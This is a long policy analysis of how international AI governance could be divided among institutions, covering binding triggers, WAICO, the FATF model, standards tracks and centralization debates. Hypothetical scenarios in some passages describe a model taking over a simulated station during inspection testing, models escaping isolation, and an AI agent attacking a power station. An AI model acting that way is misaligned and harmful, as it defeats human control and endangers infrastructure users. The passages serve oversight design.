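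Inspectors run the test on eight models already in use. On 2 June, a model that companies in 60 countries rely on takes over the simulated station on the third day of the test. The inspectors report the failure on 3 June, and governments meet by video on 5 June. The rules require them to meet but do not specify what they must decide. The developer's home government might order it to restrict the model, or other governments might suspend the model's use in their own countries.

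The process takes 89 days from confirmation to the meeting. At the rates the UN's scientific panel cites, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow by roughly a third to two-thirds in that time. The delay is uncomfortable but much shorter than the 26 months bank regulators needed for their formula after G20 leaders asked for action. The defaults also make the chain more reliable. If each handover has a 90% chance of happening on time and a default makes up for half of the late ones, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole chain about 81% of the time.

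### Binding triggers and discretion

A binding trigger requires action when a stated condition occurs. Discretion allows officials or governments to decide each time whether to act. They can then take account of unusual facts, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board did when it delayed referring Iran to the Security Council, but they can also avoid a difficult decision.

If real dangers are rare, many of the alarms that trigger automatic action can be false. Suppose a scientific body receives 200 reports a year, of which 10 describe a serious danger. Its test detects 9 of those but also wrongly flags 19 of the 190 harmless cases, so about two-thirds of its 28 alarms are false. If a second laboratory with the same accuracy and independent errors had to confirm each alarm, about 10 alarms would remain, only 2 of them false, but about 2 real dangers would be missed instead of 1. A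 single positive test is enough to justify telephoning other governments, but taking a model away from hospitals that rely on it should require confirmation and a decision by somebody accountable.

The strongest argument for automatic triggers is that a veto can block a referral. The UN Security Council can refer a situation to the International Criminal Court even if the country concerned never joined the court, as it did for Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. But in May 2014, Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria that the other 13 members supported. At the WTO, by contrast, a panel's ruling takes effect unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

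The designers of the WTO's rule underestimated how vulnerable it was to blocked appointments. The United States refused to approve new judges, and from December 2019 the appeals body had too few members to hear cases. A losing country could then keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because no one could hear the appeal. Automatic triggers for AI would need to guard against this too. For example, inspectors and committee members could stay in their posts until their successors took office.

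Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the condition for a trigger has been met. Suppose governments must meet when a model scores above 70% on a test of dangerous abilities, but only the company and the inspectors may see the score. Other governments then have to trust the inspectors. A few experts from different countries could examine the evidence in confidence and certify only whether the score exceeded 70%. The company may also try to avoid the trigger by not running the test, so the rules should treat a result that is missing after the deadline like a high score.

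Finally, two bodies may disagree about which of them should handle a problem. In 2009, small island states and others proposed controlling HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. Opponents argued that HFCs belonged in the climate talks because they warm the climate without harming ozone, and the Protocol wasn't amended to control them until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Nitrous oxide raises a similar question because it both damages ozone and warms the climate, but the Protocol doesn't control it. In July 2026, Lesotho proposed an expert assessment of the gas, then withdrew the proposal, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

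An AI incident could fall into the same kind of gap. If nobody knows whether criminals or a foreign army directed an AI agent that attacked a power station, a civilian emergency body might refuse the case because its mandate excludes military AI. Whichever body receives the report first should still have to warn the station's operators. A coordinating hub could then have seven days to decide which body investigates.

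## Universal bodies, small clubs and who joins which

Linked bodies don't need to have the same members, so a divided system can have a different entry rule for each function.

Scientific assessment and access programmes suit a universal body. A government can more easily dismiss findings if its own scientists had no chance to contribute, and access programmes exist mainly for countries that clubs leave out. Secret technical work, such as studying how a model attacks power stations, needs a small group because each additional participant could leak it. If each institute had an independent 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with ten institutes and 87% with a hundred. Verification depends more on which countries join than on how many. An inspectorate with 150 members but without the United States and China would have little frontier AI to inspect.

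### Breadth and depth

A group with more members often has to settle for weaker commitments. Suppose five states would accept at most 12, 10, 8, 3 and 1 weeks of compulsory safety testing before a model's release. A rule that all five accept can require only one week, while only the first three would accept an eight-week rule.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued that starting with the states keenest to cooperate and admitting others gradually will often produce deeper commitments than starting with every state. Gilligan (2004) showed that the trade-off can disappear if members may accept different levels of commitment, so each of the five states could promise its own maximum. That is less useful for AI, since a company could release its model from the state that requires only one week of testing and sell it online in the other four. Different levels would work better if the testing period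 depended on where the customers are rather than where the developer is.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, accepted somewhat weaker obligations in its 2024 AI convention to keep a wide group together. The negotiators exempted national security and let each party choose how to deal with private companies. A state can therefore join without applying the treaty's detailed obligations to its AI developers, provided it addresses the risks in some other way. Signatories from outside Europe include Canada, Israel and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and the European Union ratified the convention in May 2026.

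### One rule in three groups

A hypothetical rule would require developers to test models that can carry out serious cyberattacks on machines with no outside connection, let foreign inspectors confirm this, and report any escape within 24 hours. The table shows what might be left of the rule after negotiations in different groups. The percentages come from the UN scientific panel's count of notable models in 2025, and the range in the second row depends on which allies join.

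| Group | Likely result | Share of notable models from member countries |
|---|---|---|
| Universal body | Voluntary standard and a common reporting form | 100% |
| Club of allies with the United States | Binding isolation and reporting, inspections by other members | 55–67% |
| The same club without the United States | The same | At most 12% |
| United States and China | Isolation above an agreed threshold, alerts to each other | 88% |

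In the universal body, governments with leading developers would probably insist that companies isolate models only "where appropriate", and nobody would inspect. But a hospital in Kenya would at least have a government that receives the reports. The allies could agree on inspections because they already share secrets, but a Chinese laboratory could carry on as before. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, but the two countries would be unlikely to admit each other's inspectors at first, and other countries might not be told if a model escaped.

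The three groups could also all adopt the rule, but at different strengths. The universal body would define an "escape", the two rivals would promise isolation, and the allies would add inspections. Without common definitions, a company might have to report the same incident to one group but not another.

### Who may join the existing bodies

A body's rule for who can join also tends to go with a particular view of what AI governance is for. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) examined this connection in 15 AI instruments and institutions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their draft dates from June 2026, a month before states signed the agreement founding WAICO, a Chinese-led organization.

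They chose prominent examples from Western-led, universal, regional and China-led groups. Using public documents, they recorded who may join and rated the breadth of membership from 0 to 1. They gave each case up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored its emphasis on various principles as 0, 0.5 or 1 and combined five of these scores:

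orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The European Union's AI Act scores −2, with full emphasis on rights and safety and none on the other three. WAICO's proposed design scores +2.

Four of the 15 are open to every state, and all score zero or higher: the WAICO proposal, China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the UN's scientific panel and dialogue. Another four admit only states that share certain values, and all score −1 or lower: the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Council of Europe convention and the testing institutes' network. The remaining seven are regional, require a certain capability or are labelled "club", a category not listed in the paper's method. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first body to combine universal membership, no values test and an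 agenda centred on development.

That conclusion depends partly on the scale, which has three positive principles and two negative ones, so a document that fully emphasized all five would score +1 instead of 0. UNESCO's open recommendation scores +1, so it falls outside WAICO's supposedly empty corner only if that corner begins above +1. Openness also counts towards the orientation score, which could make bodies with open membership look more different from the rest than they are.

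The paper also acknowledges that it has not formally tested whether other people would give the same scores, and that it judged WAICO by its founders' statements but several other cases by negotiated legal texts.

The coding offers only weak evidence of a trade-off between breadth and depth. The four cases that screen for values average 3.5 points for machinery, such as a secretariat and voting rules, compared with 2 for the four that are open to all. But two of the open cases are Chinese initiatives that had barely any machinery yet, and without them the open average is 3. Machinery also doesn't show how demanding a body's obligations are.

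### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the signatories include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* is consistent with these counts and adds Nicaragua.

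Dominica signed the agreement on 30 July, CCTV News reported. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to Fudan University (2026). The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify. He described the organization, which already had a headquarters city, as still being set up.

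China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes the agreement's aims as promoting cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists more specific tasks. WAICO would harmonize technical standards, make systems work together and support open-source AI. These tasks fall under standards and access. Neither account mentions inspections, emergency response, a budget or how members will vote.

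The three predictions that Guey and colleagues made in June have proved fairly accurate. They expected mostly developing countries to join, and no G7 country is among the known members. They expected no political test for entry, and none appears in the official summaries. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, and only three of the 37 known members (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to it.

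But their larger claim, that WAICO will anchor a second pole in AI governance, fits less well with the other groups and agreements some members have joined. Kenya belongs to the testing institutes' network, and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024. Kenya and South Africa also signed the declaration on frontier AI that Norway and Finland launched in September. These governments seem to be seeking benefits from each group without choosing a side.

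Guey and colleagues consider WAICO most likely to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on positions to take to larger forums. This is consistent with China's plans. Guo said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places were split evenly among the other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year, enough to staff a small regulator but not to build an AI industry.

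WAICO could also duplicate the work of the International Telecommunication Union, which has universal membership and already writes technical standards. Guey and colleagues reply that the union is a specialized UN agency, not a general AI organization. That reply is weaker now that technical standards are one of WAICO's main functions. A sensible division would let existing bodies write the standards and have WAICO help its members take part in that work.

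### Three tracks for safety standards

Membership can vary even within one function, such as setting standards for frontier AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed three parallel tracks, with national safety institutes taking part in each to keep them consistent. It rated the tracks on legitimacy, expertise and how quickly they could respond to new developments.

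| Track | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the European Union, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The global ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

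The Seoul track has produced the most cooperation but has not produced the thresholds. Most of its members cooperate through the network of testing institutes. Most institutes would need wider mandates to issue formal standards, as noted in the 2024 proposal. Governments have shown little interest in granting them.

Little happened on the American-Chinese track for two years. China gained a closer counterpart to the institutes in February 2025, when several of its research organizations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. The two governments announced their incident channel in September 2026. It is close to the kind of standard the proposal had suggested for them, but they have not published a common standard.

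The global track has been the steadiest. The committee had 39 participating members and 31 published AI standards when the proposal appeared. In 2025 ISO and the IEC added guidance on assessing an AI system's impact and set requirements for auditors who certify companies' AI management. But safety institutes can influence the committee only through their national standards bodies, and the committee has not set limits for frontier models. Most of its standards also cost money to read, which is a small but needless obstacle for regulators in poor countries.

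Under the proposal, the Seoul group could write standards and later submit them to ISO's global committee. This would combine the speed of a small club with the legitimacy of a larger body, provided the committee could still change the text. If its members could only approve the text, countries outside the club would have little reason to consider the process fairer than one run by the club alone.

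### How a club's rules reach outsiders

A club can influence countries that never join. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, has 40 members, with Russia suspended since 2023. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies. The standards require banks, for example, to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

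Market access is the FATF's strongest source of pressure. The FATF asks countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to those on its "black list", which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Its "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses under supervision. It does not ask for extra checks on these countries, but banks and investors react anyway. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The true effect may be smaller, because countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that worry investors.

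Pakistan, which is not a FATF member, was on the FATF's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. The government had to complete 34 actions to get off the list, and it passed more than a dozen laws in the process. Countries in this position can get technical help from the IMF, the World Bank and their regional body. Non-members cannot vote at FATF meetings, but they have some voice there through the regional bodies that attend.

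Some outsiders eventually join. The FATF put Indonesia on an earlier version of its blacklist in 2001 and removed it in 2005. Indonesia became an observer in 2018 and a full member in 2023, after an evaluation of its laws and how well it enforced them. The five years as an observer gave Indonesian officials time to learn how the club worked and gave members time to check Indonesia's controls.

Critics object that the countries facing penalties had no part in writing the rules. This objection was especially strong at first, when none of the 23 jurisdictions blacklisted in 2000 and 2001 was a FATF member. FATF has since grey-listed several of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. In October 2024 it also decided to concentrate on richer countries and those with larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time. These changes make the lists fairer,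 but non-members such as Pakistan still have no vote.

The rules have also hurt people who had nothing to do with money laundering. Some banks dropped customers in poor countries because checking them cost more than their business was worth, and some governments used the standards as a pretext to restrict charities. The FATF revised its recommendation on non-profit organizations in 2023 to discourage such restrictions.

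An AI club could use access to chips and cloud computing as the FATF uses access to banks, or make trade with a country depend on certifying its regulator. It would risk the same kind of side effect, since a cloud company might drop every hospital in a listed country instead of checking which customers are dangerous. Members could reduce the risk by protecting essential services from the start. They should also evaluate themselves first and publish the results, since they would have most of the dangerous models.

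### The American position and the excluded states

All these arrangements depend on what the United States is willing to join. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Later that month, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracy and centralized control would hold the technology back.

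The United States does accept some forms of cooperation, however. It endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, and India joined Pax Silica there, an American-led club for securing supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Seven months later Washington agreed to the dialogue and incident channel with Beijing. In November it opposed the UN committee's draft affirming the UN's role in AI discussions. The United States therefore fairly consistently prefers direct deals with its main rival and small groups it can lead. A plan for dividing governance could work with that preference by putting sensitive commitments in small groups, but the United States might still refuse duties towards the universal body.

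Countries outside those groups have reason to worry that clubs will make the decisions while universal bodies only talk. In 2024 the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, while seven countries belonged to all of them. At WAICO's launch, Secretary-General Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO gives many of the excluded countries a seat, but China is its only member that is a leading developer of frontier AI, so a seat there gives Kenya no say in how an American laboratory tests its agents.

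For now, the complaint overstates what the clubs have decided, since companies still make most decisions about testing and releasing frontier models. Excluded states therefore have some time to ask for procedural rights before stricter rules exist. For example, a club could send its draft rules to the UN's Global Dialogue 60 days before adopting them and answer objections in writing. It could also reserve observer seats for regional organizations such as the African Union. Neither concession would let outsiders veto a rule, so a club could accept both without giving up the speed that makes it useful.

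## Whether division keeps the benefits of centralization

Separate membership rules make a divided system more flexible, but each extra body needs its own meetings, budget and staff. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and arms treaties to compare a central AI body with a fragmented group of institutions. They conclude that a central body would have more political power and make participation more efficient, but would be slower, more brittle and less able to get a large membership to agree to strict rules. They also find that forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement. A planned division lies between the two arrangements they compared, so their findings apply to it only in part.

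### Six considerations and the cases behind them

Political power is the ability to influence governments and other organizations. The paper's main example is the WTO, whose members generally have to offer one another equal trade terms. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. The UN Environment Programme has much less influence, because overlapping environmental treaties do not have to defer to it. But the WTO's power turned out to be fragile, because the United States could halt its appeals process by blocking new judges.

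The argument that centralization improves efficiency and participation draws on environmental agreements, which number in the hundreds. Governments have to send officials to separate meetings, write separate reports and pay for separate secretariats. Suppose a small country has two officials for AI, and five bodies each require two weeks of meetings and three weeks of reporting a year, for a total of 25 weeks of work. A single agency with four weeks of meetings and one six-week report would require 10. A planned division could save much of the extra time with back-to-back meetings and a common reporting form.

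Cihon and colleagues use trade talks as evidence that centralized bodies are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. This is weaker evidence against central bodies than it seems, because both negotiations belonged to the same trade regime, and the later one involved more countries and subjects. If all 193 UN members negotiated five separate charters, they could easily take as long.

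A brittle institution cannot adapt when circumstances change. The paper cites the International Labour Organization's difficulty in reforming its rule-making in the 1990s, and accusations that companies had undue influence on WHO during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on a single agency. However, if governance is divided, a powerful company can afford to send people to every forum while a small charity cannot, so it is unclear which arrangement resists lobbying better. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation could make a central body less brittle.

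The trade-off between broad membership and strict rules shaped the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Its negotiators included few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States left in 2020 anyway, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A small American-led group, the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, got voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Some scholars think it did better for that reason, but because the commitments were voluntary, the smaller group did not produce stricter rules.

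Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution seems most likely to give the desired result. Rich countries, for example, resisted discussing intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference and later moved the issue into the WTO. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when talks under a UN weapons convention stalled. They and sympathetic governments negotiated a ban elsewhere, the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. At the G7 in 2019, the United States rejected the French and Canadian plan for an international panel on AI, and negotiations moved to the OECD.

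Policy coordination can develop without a central authority. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and many smaller trade treaties came together in the World Trade Organization (WTO), though this took nearly half a century. Climate negotiators have also asked other organizations to reduce emissions in their own fields, and several have tried.

### The three arrangements compared

The table extends these considerations to a planned division with a coordinating hub. An asterisk marks a judgement based on reasoning alone or on very few cases.

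| Consideration | Single agency | Planned division with a hub | Unplanned regime complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | High if the major powers join, because they have no rival body to turn to | Moderate, because the hub can publicize failures but cannot give orders | Low, because no body can act for the others |
| Efficiency and participation | Best for small states, which attend one set of meetings | Nearly as good if the bodies share staff and reports* | Poor, because small states miss meetings and bodies compete for experts |
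| Slowness and brittleness | Slow to create, and one deadlock can stop everything* | Several charters to negotiate, but one body can stall while others work* | Quick to start, but nobody has to fill the gaps |
| Breadth against depth | One membership has to suit every function | Each function can have its own members* | Strict clubs and broad forums coexist but may ignore each other |
| Forum shopping | Difficult, though a state can still leave | Charters assign each subject, but powerful states may move it anyway* | Easy, mostly for powerful states |
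| Policy coordination | One leadership can align the rules | Depends on deadlines that governments respect* | Possible, but it may take decades |

Most of the asterisks are in the middle column because researchers have few planned divisions to study. The Financial Stability Board is the closest example, but it inherited most of the bodies it coordinates. A hub that exists only on paper also looks better than it should when compared with real institutions, whose faults are already known.

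Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring the existing AI bodies before deciding whether to centralize, to see if their rules conflict, if they coordinate and if anyone fills the gaps. Their methods include surveying practitioners, mapping which institutions cite one another, and using software to find contradictions between documents. At the end of 2026, open conflict between rules seems rare, largely because so few of the rules are binding. The bodies coordinate to some extent, as in the UN panel's use of the International AI Safety Report, but the gaps in inspection and emergency response remain.

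### Whether a division of labour develops by itself

The political scientists Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argue that overlapping institutions often sort out their own roles, without states having to negotiate a plan. A government that belongs to two overlapping bodies is subject to both sets of rules, so it has reason to keep them from contradicting each other even if it prefers one body. They expect the most sophisticated arrangements when the two bodies' supporters are about equally powerful, because then neither side can impose its preference.

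One of the two disputes they examined concerned genetically modified crops. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 lets countries refuse such crops as a precaution when the evidence is incomplete, which was in tension with the WTO's requirement that restrictions be scientifically justified. The protocol came to provide procedures for assessing imports, while the WTO hears complaints about unjustified restrictions.

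The other dispute concerned medicines. WTO patent rules that took effect in 1995 threatened to keep drugs expensive in poor countries. Under pressure from developing countries, WTO members declared in 2001 that the rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. In 2003 they agreed to let countries export cheap copies of patented drugs to those that could not make their own. The WTO kept its authority over patents, while WHO advised governments on access to medicines.

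Both disputes were bitter, which makes the results more impressive. But two successes do not show how often overlapping bodies fail to adjust. The medicines dispute took eight years to produce an export rule, and by 2020 only Rwanda had imported drugs under it. The mechanism also works only if some countries belong to both bodies. Of the ten founding members of the testing institutes' network, only Kenya is known to have joined the Chinese-led WAICO.

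*Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (Pratt 2018) tested a related idea on a much larger sample, using more than 2,000 policy documents from international organizations that work on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring. Pratt recorded when one organization accepted another's authority or rules. Organizations that deferred to each other were more likely to concentrate on separate parts of the subject. Deference may not have caused this division, because organizations that already do different work may find it easy to defer. Organizations with weaker member states also tended to defer to those with more powerful ones, which implies that a division organizations arrange themselves may reflect power more than competence. In AI, a body of developing countries might defer to a club that includes the United States even on subjects its own members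 know better, such as how AI fails in their languages.

States can also reorganize institutions deliberately. According to *Ordering global governance complexes*, a study of civil aviation, order can emerge from below, but states often create it from the top down by dissolving bodies, merging them or changing their mandates. After the Second World War, for example, the International Civil Aviation Organization replaced an older commission on air navigation.

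AI institutions show little sign so far of having divided the work among themselves. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025) compared more than a hundred of them on the same set of features. According to Guey and colleagues' summary of the results, the institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ only weakly in function. Geith's earlier *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* set out to map AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 by scale, diversity, density and hierarchy.

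Weak differentiation is to be expected if many bodies write principles and few do anything else. However, the coding by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg ends before the newest bodies appeared, and ten years may be too short for roles to settle. Their finding is therefore a reason not to rely on self-organization in the near term, but it doesn't rule out relying on it later.

### Working with the institutions that exist

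Several researchers would build on the regime complex anyway. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick responded to a proposal by OpenAI's founders for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They thought the world would more likely end up with several institutions, some sharing a function and others serving different ones. This forecast has largely proved correct since 2024, but that does not mean the arrangement is adequate. Several of the new bodies, including WAICO, duplicate existing work.

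Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that improving the existing "weak" regime complex, by strengthening its institutions and coordinating them better, is both the most realistic option and the most desirable. They see competition between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement over priorities as obstacles to anything more ambitious. Their proposal resembles a planned division without new bodies. It could work well for standards and scientific assessment, but it is less promising for verification because there is no AI inspectorate to strengthen.

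Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* likewise calls consolidation premature, and argues that varied, decentralized efforts suit a technology that is still developing quickly. Brookings' later article, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, explains how separate instruments could stay coherent without becoming identical. It describes some instruments as "anchors" that provide a common basis, and identifies "hooks" that connect others to them. For example, the G7's reporting framework for AI developers can connect to the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act. A company might then save effort by reusing parts of one report for the other, but this link does not give anyone the right to check whether the reports are true.

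### The case for dividing the work

One of the main arguments for separate bodies is that they contain failure. Faude, in *International institutions in hard times*, connects overlapping institutions with the resilience of global governance. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of being paralysed in a given decade, whatever its size. A single agency performing five functions has a 10% chance of losing all five. If five bodies perform one function each and fail independently, the chance of losing all five functions is 1 in 100,000, but the chance of losing at least one is 41%. The average loss is half a function in both cases.

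Dividing governance among institutions makes total failure rarer and partial failure more common. This is worthwhile if the remaining institutions are still useful, as the Global Fund was after the United States left WHO. But if inspectors cannot work without a standard, they also have to stop when the institution that sets it is lost. Letting them keep using the last agreed standard can reduce this dependence.

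Supporters of division also argue that a specialized body can develop more expertise. An office that only does emergency response can hire people who are good at it and practise every week. Brookings adds that no single government or body can handle all of AI's challenges. But a large agency can also have specialist departments, and Cihon and colleagues warn that separate organizations have to compete for the same machine-learning experts. Five bodies might share a pool of 50 experts instead of each trying to hire 20. Independence is a better reason than expertise for putting inspectors in a separate body.

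Issues are harder to negotiate separately within a single agency. Some researchers have proposed splitting rules for autonomous weapons into treaties on testing, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states can accept at least some of them. Chatham House considers enforceable AI agreements politically untenable for the United States and China at present. The two governments nevertheless agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel. They might not have reached that agreement yet if they had needed to settle inspections first.

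One objection to division is that separate talks stop states from trading a concession on one subject for a gain on another. A country that wants cheap access to AI can offer to accept inspectors in return, but it has less reason to do so once another treaty has secured that access. States could open the access agreement first and make later payments under it conditional on joining the inspection agreement. This would preserve some of the bargain without delaying the first payments.

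### The case against it

Dividing the work can leave gaps, because each body can plausibly think a case belongs to another. A hub that assigns unclaimed cases could reduce this risk, but it could not close a gap that governments want to keep, such as the exclusion of military AI from the UN panel's mandate. A single agency would probably exclude military AI too.

The cost of duplicating staff is easier to estimate. If five bodies each employ 20 lawyers, translators and administrators, they need 100 people for work that 40 might do in a single agency. At $150,000 a post, the difference is $9 million a year. That is a real expense for an international organization, but small compared with the damage from a serious AI accident, and shared offices could eliminate much of it. The extra work for small governments is a more serious problem, because lawyers shared by the institutions cannot attend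 meetings on a country's behalf.

Blame shifting is harder to fix. After a power station fails, inspectors could blame a vague standard, standard-setters could blame late scientific advice, and scientists could blame companies that withheld evidence, and all of them might be partly right. A public record of when each body received and passed on information would help outsiders work out what happened, and each emergency could have one body responsible for the overall response. Departments in a single agency would blame each other too, but their director would have to answer for the result, while a hub's director would answer only for the hub.

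Finally, states may create the easy bodies first and never create the difficult ones. A government can join a scientific panel and a training programme, announce that it supports AI safety, and then decline to discuss inspections. The AI bodies founded by the end of 2026 fit this pattern.

When states fail to create one of several planned institutions, a weak substitute can grow into a strong one, but in trade this took 47 years. In 1944 the United States and its allies planned separate institutions for money and for reconstruction, which became the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They later negotiated a third, the International Trade Organization, but in 1950 the American government gave up trying to get it through Congress. GATT, meant as a temporary agreement, took its place until the much stronger WTO replaced it in 1995. For AI, states could write the institution that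 is hardest to agree on into the first agreement and set a date for it to begin work once enough countries have ratified.

Centralization would not necessarily avoid this problem. Governments might agree to a single agency only if it had almost no powers. Cihon and colleagues think a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it can last for years and hinder better efforts.

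### Who would draw up the plan

Maas, who helped write the 2020 paper on centralization, returned to the subject in a 2025 book. The Institute for Law & AI's summary of the book, also titled *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, lists three kinds of change that AI institutions will have to handle: new uses and effects of AI systems, changes that AI makes to international law itself, and shifts in the politics among the institutions. According to Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Maas offers a set of options and ways to judge them instead of a single blueprint. He prefers rules about what AI systems can do to bans on particular techniques, which often have both harmless and dangerous uses.

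Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, objects that the book does not explain who would build what it proposes. He counts more than 400 uses of the word "we" in it and "not a single mention of an architect". Companies decide what AI to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. States can control chips, markets and the companies themselves, but their aims often differ and they may change their minds. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

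This objection is most damaging to a planned division. A regime complex can grow without anyone planning it, and one founding conference could in principle create a single agency. A planned division needs someone to keep several agreements consistent for years as governments change. The United States had enough power to play this role in 1944, and the financial crisis gave G20 leaders a reason to play it together in 2009. Chesterman thinks major institutional change requires a crisis, although he acknowledges that governments acted quickly on ozone.

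A less ambitious plan would need less central design. Each new body's charter could set its own deadlines and defaults for passing on findings. Canada, Kenya and other middle powers could write such clauses for the bodies they join without first agreeing on the whole system. This way they could make sure that a warning reaches their hospitals, though they could not arrange inspections of American and Chinese laboratories.

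Companies would still influence which parts of the plan worked. Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI firms took part in the OECD's expert group but seemed less interested in UN forums. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists which overall architecture companies and other non-state actors prefer as a question for further research. If companies prefer a regime complex because they can choose the most convenient forum, they may resist a planned division even when their governments support it.

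### When each arrangement does better

A single agency does better than several specialized ones when the task is narrow, the states whose participation it needs already agree on it, and the parts of the task have to change together. The clearest example is the worldwide limit on AI training in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The agency also needs secure funding and a voting rule that prevents any one country from stopping it from acting.

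A planned division does better when states agree on some functions but not others, or when functions need different members. Each body must also be useful by itself, as when an emergency body can warn hospitals before any country accepts inspectors. The plan needs at least one government or group influential enough to get deadlines into the charters, and a hub with enough staff to notice when a body misses one. If governments will not accept deadlines, a planned division may work no better than the regime complex and cost more to set up.

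An unplanned regime complex works better while the risks are poorly understood and mistakes do little harm. Several institutes can try different tests, and the others can copy whichever works. It is more likely to organize itself if the bodies share many members and the supporters of each are about equally strong. It works worst for tasks that burden the states that have to accept them, such as inspection, and for emergencies in which hours matter. Governments could therefore let several bodies experiment with test methods while agreeing now on who must respond when an AI agent escapes.
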